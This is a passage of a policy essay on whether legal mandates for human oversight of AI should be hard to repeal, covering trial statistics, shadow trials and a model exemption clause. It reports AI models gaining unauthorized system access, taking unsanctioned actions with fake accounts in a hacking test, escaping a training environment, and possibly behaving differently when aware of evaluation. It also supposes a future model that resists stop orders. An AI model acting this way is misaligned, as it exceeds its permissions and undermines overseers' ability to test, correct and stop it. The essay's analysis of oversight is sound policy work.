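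Ranchordás also warns that governments often design these experiments badly. If only the most careful banks volunteer for a trial without loan reviewers, good results say little about other banks. Choosing participants at random would solve this, but it means treating similar people differently. The CJEU accepted some unequal treatment of this kind in *Arcelor* (2008). It let the EU start its emissions trading scheme with steel and leave out competing industries, because the EU was introducing a complex new system step by step and had used objective criteria. It is uncertain whether the Court would be as tolerant when an individual loses a safeguard.

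### How many cases are enough

Suppose a system makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious error in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so testers who see no serious error in *n* cases can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, made it widely known in medicine.

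| To show that serious errors are rarer than | Error-free cases needed | Time at 10,000 cases a year | Time at 200 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 11 days | 18 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 years | 150 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,000 years | 150,000 years |

A single serious error raises the second row's requirement from 30,000 cases to about 47,000, and two errors raise it to about 63,000.

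A system that is safer than the law requires can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. To have a 90 percent chance, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. If a legislature demands a record with no errors, a system therefore has to be far safer than the legal limit to be likely to pass.

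In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars and calculated that the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. That seemed out of reach for a test fleet at the time, but Waymo's cars had covered nearly that distance by June 2026.

The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble future ones and that somebody notices every error. Thirty thousand loan files from a year of full employment may reveal little about errors in a recession. If examiners miss half of the serious errors, finding none in 30,000 cases shows only that the rate is below 1 in 5,000.

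### A mandate can block its own test

Waymo could collect its data because California issued permits in stages. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, points out that using the cars on real roads gave the company data that simulators could not. A bank that must have a person review contested refusals cannot gather comparable data on what happens without that review.

A shadow trial avoids much of this problem. The software records a decision in every case, but the human decides without seeing it, and only the human's decision takes effect. Examiners later compare both decisions with the correct answer, or with the best available judgment of it. No one loses a safeguard, so the trial can run without changing a mandate that requires human review.

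Shadow trials can't show how people would behave without a human reviewer. Applicants may start tailoring their answers to the software, and a company may test its updates less carefully when no reviewer will see the results. A regulator could look for such effects by removing the reviewer from a small random share of cases, but only if the law allows it.

Audits of past cases are cheaper because the records already exist, but a first audit that finds nothing may simply have missed the relevant records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of the models' work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some relevant records, and the company found a fourth incident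 in August while preparing material for outside evaluators. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

### Models change before trials end

A trial of loan decisions might need two years to show who repays. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the length would grow about a hundredfold during the trial. Credit software may not improve that fast, but the bank would probably be using another version by the time the results came out, as happened with the Swedish mammography software.

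A trial of one version of the software doesn't guarantee that later versions will be at least as safe. Newer versions are usually better on average, but an update can fix a hundred common errors and introduce a rare, serious one. Regulators could require each new version to pass a shorter test on stored cases from the original trial. They would have to keep those cases secret, or the maker could adjust the software to get those particular cases right.

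### Systems can behave differently under test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Advanced AI models create a related problem without anyone intending to cheat, because they can sometimes infer that they are being tested.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. Even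 43 runs without such actions would have shown only that they occur in fewer than about 7 percent of runs, assuming the model behaves the same way outside tests.

To run such a model without human oversight, a company would have to show that the model is not misaligned, meaning that it does not act against its users' intentions. The best public attempts so far fall well short of proof. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, but listed evaluation awareness (models recognizing when they are being tested) and sudden changes in larger models among the argument's limitations.

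METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based on limited abilities can't justify removing human oversight for long, because it weakens as models become more capable.

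The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for a second assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers.

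The two organizations can also disagree about whether a model has reached a limit. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments, and that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

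These problems are much smaller for a conventional credit model, which calculates a score from 30 numbers and cannot detect that it is being tested. A regulator can rerun it on old applications and get the same answers. A mandate could therefore be easier to relax for simple software than for the most capable AI.

### A clause that could relax a mandate

A legislature that wanted evidence to count could add a clause along these lines:

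1. The oversight duty applies unless a regulator grants an exemption for a particular system and use.
2. Before any trial, the regulator publishes which errors count, how heavily each one weighs, and the highest acceptable rate of grave errors.
3. The applicant runs a shadow trial. Independent examiners with full access to the system and the data publish the results, and the applicant cannot veto them.
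4. The regulator grants the exemption only if the trial shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the system alone is no worse than the current human process by more than a margin set in advance. The system must also stay below the limit for grave errors and must not do worse for any group that discrimination law protects.
5. The exemption lifts only the duty that the trial tested. People must still be able to stop the system, and auditors check a random sample of its decisions.
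6. The exemption ends after two years unless new data support it. It ends earlier if the system changes significantly and fails a repeat test, or if the auditors find too many errors.
7. The legislature lists decisions that a human must make whatever the evidence shows.

The second point requires people to define "better" before they know who will win. The fourth resembles the test that large American railroads must pass to run one-person trains. The seventh protects people who object to automated decisions for reasons other than accuracy, but they would have to persuade a legislature to put their case on the list.

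### Testing the clause on a loan

Suppose the bank in Lyon wants software instead of loan officers to reconsider contested refusals. The regulator defines an error as a result based on a false or missing fact. It does not use repayment as the measure. Most people in a risky group still repay, so refusing someone who would have repaid is not necessarily a mistake.

An officer decides 1,000 contested refusals as before. The software receives the same documents, including anything the applicant has added, and records an answer that the officer doesn't see. A panel of experienced lenders then investigates every case without knowing which answer was the officer's. Suppose the panel finds the officers wrong in 50 cases and the software wrong in 30. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, so the software passes this part of the test.

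The bank could run this trial today, because every applicant still gets a human review. It could act on the result only if the EU amended Article 22. National legislation would not be enough, since the CJEU requires human review even for automated decisions that a law authorizes. Article 14 of the AI Act would not need to change, because the bank would keep the ability to override the software.

The woman in Lyon could still submit proof of her parental leave, and the software would have to take it into account. If it refused her again, she could ask for an explanation but not for a person to review the decision. Anyone who thinks she is entitled to be heard by a human would call that a loss, even with 20 fewer errors per 1,000 cases.

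A trial of 1,000 cases is too small to rule out rare errors. If no one's file gets mixed up with a stranger's during the trial, the regulator can conclude only that such mix-ups happen in fewer than 3 cases in 1,000. That may be acceptable for loans, because the audits in point 5 would continue and a bank can usually correct a wrongful refusal. The software would also have to pass the trial again whenever the bank retrained it significantly.

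### Testing the clause on a weapon

Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so an example of the clause at work needs a stricter rule. Suppose Congress had passed the rule that most Americans in the February poll wanted, which requires a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The Army now asks to exempt the drone that searches ten square kilometers for one model of tank.

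The regulator, here perhaps an independent testing office with security clearance, limits mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles to 1 in 10,000 attacks. To show that it meets this limit, the Army would need 30,000 attacks without such an error. At 200 realistic trials a year, with decoys and jamming, that would take 150 years. Simulations could supply millions of attacks within days, but they would include only the tricks their programmers had thought of.

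A shadow trial in wartime would produce better data. Operators would choose every target, and the software would record what it would have chosen. If the software chose no civilian vehicles over 2,000 strikes, the Army could claim that it chooses them at a rate below about 1 in 670, which is still far from the limit. Investigators would also need to establish what each target was, often in enemy-held territory, and the enemy might change its decoys the following month.

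The drone would therefore fail even if it were safer than its operators, and civilians could die from human mistakes that the machine would have avoided. Congress could reduce that risk by setting a looser limit based on how often operators hit civilian vehicles, but it would first need an honest count of those errors.

Evidence would have a better chance of relaxing the mandate for a gun that defends a ship against missiles. The Navy can test the gun on many target drones over open sea, where there are few civilians, and can usually see what it hit. The directive already exempts such defensive weapons from its senior reviews when an operator supervises them, but the exemption covers the whole category and doesn't require a measured error rate.

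Congress could use the seventh point to rule out an exemption for weapons that target people. It would also have to decide whether the deputy secretary of defense could waive the clause for "urgent military need." If so, the Army could field the tank-hunting drone in the next war even if the drone hadn't passed the test.

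## Whether difficulty of repeal is a fault or a safeguard

If the bank in Lyon ran its trial and the software did better than the loan officers, the EU could still take years to amend Article 22, and Parliament or the Council could refuse. Whether that is a fault in the law or a safeguard depends largely on whether it is worse to release a system from human oversight too early or too late.

### The argument for easier repeal

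The argument has four steps:

1. The law requires human oversight because people do not yet know how far they can trust AI systems.
2. That uncertainty may shrink.
3. A rule that outlasts its reason does harm. It makes decisions worse, holds back benefits and, if AI systems come to have interests, may wrong them.
4. Lawmakers should therefore be able to end the rule once its reason has gone.

Anthropic starts from much the same premise in the document it uses to train Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to put not undermining human oversight above even its ethical values "during the current period of development," because training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values without anyone noticing, including the model itself. Anthropic expects the restrictions to loosen as researchers get better at checking for such values.

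The argument applies only to the extent that a mandate rests on doubts about performance, and legislators had other reasons too. In 1990 the European Commission wanted people to take part in decisions that matter to them, and that reason still holds when software becomes more reliable. Someone who thinks being judged by a machine is an affront to dignity would reject the argument altogether.

Those doubts may well shrink for a simple credit model, because a few years of good records would settle most of them. The most capable AI is a harder case. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI may surpass people. In a passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they warn that even a perfectly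 aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, growing capability adds a reason for oversight even as better alignment removes one.

### What an outdated rule costs

A reviewer who adds errors does obvious harm. When software is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, the loan officer in the earlier arithmetic adds about 75 net errors per 10,000 decisions. But some kinds of oversight cost much less. Askell and colleagues compare what happens when an AI accepts human correction and when it doesn't:

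| | The AI accepts correction | The AI does not accept correction |
|---|---|---|
| Its values are good | Very little is lost | Things may go well, but by luck |
| Its values are bad | People can avert the disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

They conclude that accepting correction has small expected downsides and large expected benefits. This is persuasive for a power to stop a system, which imposes little burden until somebody uses it, but much less so for a duty to review every file, which takes up staff time and may add errors every working day. The comparison therefore supports keeping Article 14's stop button more than it supports keeping a requirement that a loan officer review every file.

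The possibility that oversight wrongs AI systems also matters more for some mandates than for others. Askell and colleagues call Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" and accept that Anthropic may be imposing controls "we would regret" if it could verify the model's trustworthiness. They are most troubled by asking Claude not to resist shutdown and retraining. A person who reviews a loan refusal does not harm the software that wrote it, even if software can have interests, so this concern adds almost nothing to the case against Article 22. It could one day count against a permanent rule that people may halt any AI for any reason.

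The last step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because lawmakers can already end all three mandates. Making repeal easier would help them do so for any reason. Brazil's president, for example, removed the human reviewer to protect the supply of credit, without a trial of how reviewers performed. If the worry is that rules stay in force despite evidence against them, lawmakers need a procedure for changing rules in response to evidence, and reducing the number of veto points would not create one.

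### The argument for a high bar

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. Pressure to drop oversight will come before the evidence that dropping it is safe.
2. A premature release may be irreversible.
3. A late release usually is not.
4. Lawmakers should therefore make oversight hard to remove, and accept that some rules will outlast their reasons.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a detailed case that there will be pressure to loosen human oversight. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power, because machines become the more competitive choice for one task after another. Companies that keep strict human oversight would fall behind those that let AI decide, perhaps until they could no longer compete. Governments would face the same pressure from rival governments.

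A bank that dismisses its loan officers saves their salaries that month, but it may never learn how many good applicants the software refuses. Opponents of an oversight requirement can therefore cite the savings long before anybody has counted the errors. Recent politics fits this pattern. The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, and the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 without an impact assessment.

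Companies sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, "at a real competitive cost," after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Both companies acted voluntarily, and Anthropic's delay lasted at least six weeks. But OpenAI argues that cautious companies will be left behind without shared rules.

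*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, much of the pressure to repeal oversight requirements would ease, although existing AI is enough to tempt a bank to replace its loan officers. The evidence can also support repeal, since software that is cheaper than a loan officer is sometimes better at the job too.

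### Weighing early against late release

A simple model shows what the high-bar argument depends on. Let *q* be the probability that a system no longer needs oversight. If lawmakers release it wrongly, it does extra harm *h* each year for the *t* years they take to restore oversight. If they keep oversight needlessly, that costs *d* each year for the *T* years they take to remove it. Release has the lower expected cost if

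(1 − *q*)*ht* < *qdT*

If a year of either mistake is equally bad, so that *h* = *d*, lawmakers should release the system only when *q* is above *t*/(*t* + *T*):

| Years to restore oversight (*t*) | Years to remove it (*T*) | Release if the chance that it is unnecessary exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 40 | 8 | 83% |
| 40 | 2 | 95% |

The model ignores what people learn while they wait. That favors waiting, unless the mandate also blocks the trials they would learn from.

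In the first row, lawmakers can correct a premature release quickly but need eight years to remove a useless rule, so they should release the system from oversight even if it probably still needs it. Under the model, a high standard of proof is justified only when restoring oversight takes much longer than removing it, so the argument for a high standard may hold for some systems and not others.

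California's motor vehicle department restored the human driver on freeways in six days. The EU could not restore human oversight of loan decisions that quickly. If it repealed Article 22 and regretted it, reinstating the article would have to clear the same veto points that now make it hard to repeal. A high bar to changing the law is thus one reason a premature repeal would be hard to reverse.

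A repeal can also become harder to reverse for reasons outside the legal process. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it does. Twenty years after a repeal, a bank might find few people who knew how to assess a borrower. Companies that had grown rich without oversight could spend some of their profits on opposing its return.

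Kulveit and colleagues fear an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence across a whole society. They draw a comparison with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to respond to them. If AI systems produced most of a government's revenue and staffed its army and police, citizens who wanted oversight back might still have votes but little else to bargain with. This is speculative, and ending human review at every bank in Europe would not bring it about. But if the process is gradual, no single relaxation of oversight will stand out as dangerous.

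Current law is nearly the reverse of what follows from this reasoning. Article 22, which covers decisions such as automated loan refusals, is much harder to change than Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, even though a bank can usually correct a wrongful refusal and nobody can correct a wrongful strike.

### Whether a late release can always be put right

Lawmakers can repeal an outdated oversight rule, but they often cannot reverse the harm it has already done. For example, if autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a legislature that allows them only after a war cannot bring back the people those weapons would have spared.

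Delaying repeal can also change who can decide. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. A country that kept its mandates for 20 years and then dropped them would not automatically regain its economic position.

In the most extreme case, a rule could never end. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) describe a feature of the long-term future as locked in once the range of likely outcomes for it has become much narrower. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. Such an institution could store, without loss, both its goals and AI minds able to apply them to new cases. It could keep copies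 in many places and consult a fresh copy of the original whenever its working systems seemed to drift from those goals. If it also held uncontested military and economic power, it could stop anyone from overthrowing it.

Past attempts at permanence failed partly because rulers died, foreigners invaded or new technology changed what people valued. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but Aten and gave monuments names meaning that they would last forever. After his death the old religion returned and many of the monuments came down. AI officials would not have to die, so that cause of failure need not apply to them.

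Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. If they are right, an institution of this kind could preserve an oversight rule as easily as it could a religion, and people might have to approve every machine's decision long after anyone remembered why. An ordinary statute is far less durable. Article 22 depends on regulators and judges who retire and on legislators who can change their minds. The danger would begin if people handed enforcement to systems that nobody could alter, which oversight mandates help to prevent.

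### Whether today's legislators may bind later ones

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living," meaning that each generation may use it but not bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law should lapse after that period. Under this principle the GDPR, adopted in 2016, would expire in 2035.

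Jefferson also considered the reply that later generations can repeal laws they dislike. He thought repeal was no substitute for expiry, because factions, corruption and other obstacles keep majorities from getting their way. Madison answered that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens, and that laws which kept lapsing would leave people unsure of their rights. Both points apply to Article 22. Critics who want to repeal it must overcome obstacles that its drafters never had to justify. But if it expired unless renewed, people who rely on it could lose it whenever legislators failed to agree on a renewal.

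Legally, an ordinary statute binds later legislators only until they repeal it. The moral objection to binding them grows stronger as repeal gets harder. It would be strongest if the CJEU held that the EU Charter requires human review of loan decisions, because legislators could not then remove the requirement by an ordinary repeal.

Some mandates can be defended well against this objection. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could be good for an institution to resist all change except from sources that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. A rule that people must be able to stop very powerful AI systems would limit one choice for later voters, but it would help keep them in charge of the rest, as rules on fair elections do. Later voters could govern themselves without a rule that an employee must reread loan refusals. Today's legislators therefore have a much stronger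 case for entrenching the power to stop AI than for entrenching the duty to review loan refusals.

### Temporary for developers, indefinite in law

The companies that build the most capable models describe their limits as provisional. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic aims to give Claude more autonomy "as trust increases," but they give no date or test. Altman says OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence "can increase over time," as Landymore reports. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI frames AGI as a political and economic question*, Altman also says OpenAI should be cautious when unsure what to let users do, and should relax those constraints only with more evidence.

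OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's formal framework for model behavior (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), has also moved toward relying on models' judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, though they remain subject to human oversight.

Article 22 and Article 14, by contrast, have no end date. Part of the difference is harmless. A company can readily call a rule temporary because it can revise its own document whenever it likes, while a statute applies until someone changes it. The texts also govern different things, since Anthropic's constitution is meant to shape whether a model resists correction and Article 14 requires companies to make correction possible.

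Anthropic's policy and EU law could still conflict. Suppose that in 2032 Anthropic decides a new model has earned more trust, and trains it to keep going when it is confident that an order to stop is mistaken. A bank in Lyon could not lawfully use that model to score loans, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act would still require that a person be able to interrupt it.

There are good reasons to let the statute prevail in such a case. A developer earns more from a model that customers can leave unsupervised, so it should not be the only judge of when oversight may end. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a wiser civilization would develop AI with "less commercial pressure." But if the developer is right, the law will keep requiring oversight that no longer serves its purpose. The AI Act's periodic evaluations come closest to a scheduled review of whether that has happened.

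Developers' promises have the opposite weakness, since a company can drop them without anyone else's consent. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes a process stricter than that but much looser than the U.S. Constitution's requirement that three quarters of the states approve an amendment. Before making changes, Anthropic would always consult Amanda Askell, the lead author of Claude's constitution, and the latest Claude Opus model, and it would announce publicly if it overruled either. Congress similarly lets the Pentagon change Directive 3000.09 freely as long as it reports the change.

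### Hard to repeal, open to exceptions

Lawmakers could also keep a mandate hard to repeal but let a regulator exempt one system, for one use and a limited time, when trial results support it. In the model above, this shortens both delays, because needless oversight of that system can end without a new statute and a mistaken exemption expires on its own. The American rule on train crews already works roughly this way.

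Exemptions can add up, however. If a regulator granted 12 exemptions that each covered a different 6 percent of automated loan refusals, 72 percent would no longer get human review, without the legislature having voted for that. The legislature could cap the exempt share at, say, 20 percent and require its own vote to exceed the cap.

An exemption may also be hard to reverse in practice. Once every bank has dismissed its reviewers, a regulator will hesitate to let the exemption lapse, because lending might stop while the banks hired and trained new ones. To avoid this, banks might have to keep enough reviewers to resume the work, which would reduce the savings.

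Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI, including oversight mandates, mostly as stopgaps. They argue that the more value a limit sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get around it. Defenders of oversight therefore have their own reason to accept exceptions. If banks could lawfully drop reviews that achieve nothing, they would have less to gain from turning the remaining reviews into a formality.

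OpenAI's November proposal has a similar structure, in which developers would pass each limit by showing that their safeguards were adequate. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a "way of saying there are no limits." The criticism has force because, as Constantin notes, the proposal does not specify where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. But a movable limit still constrains developers if someone else judges their evidence and sometimes refuses to let them proceed.

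An exemption's expiry date only helps if people can still switch the system off. A regulator can end an exemption for loan software because the bank can disconnect the software. An AI capable of resisting might prevent that, so any exemption would have to preserve people's power to stop it, at least until researchers could verify how it would behave.
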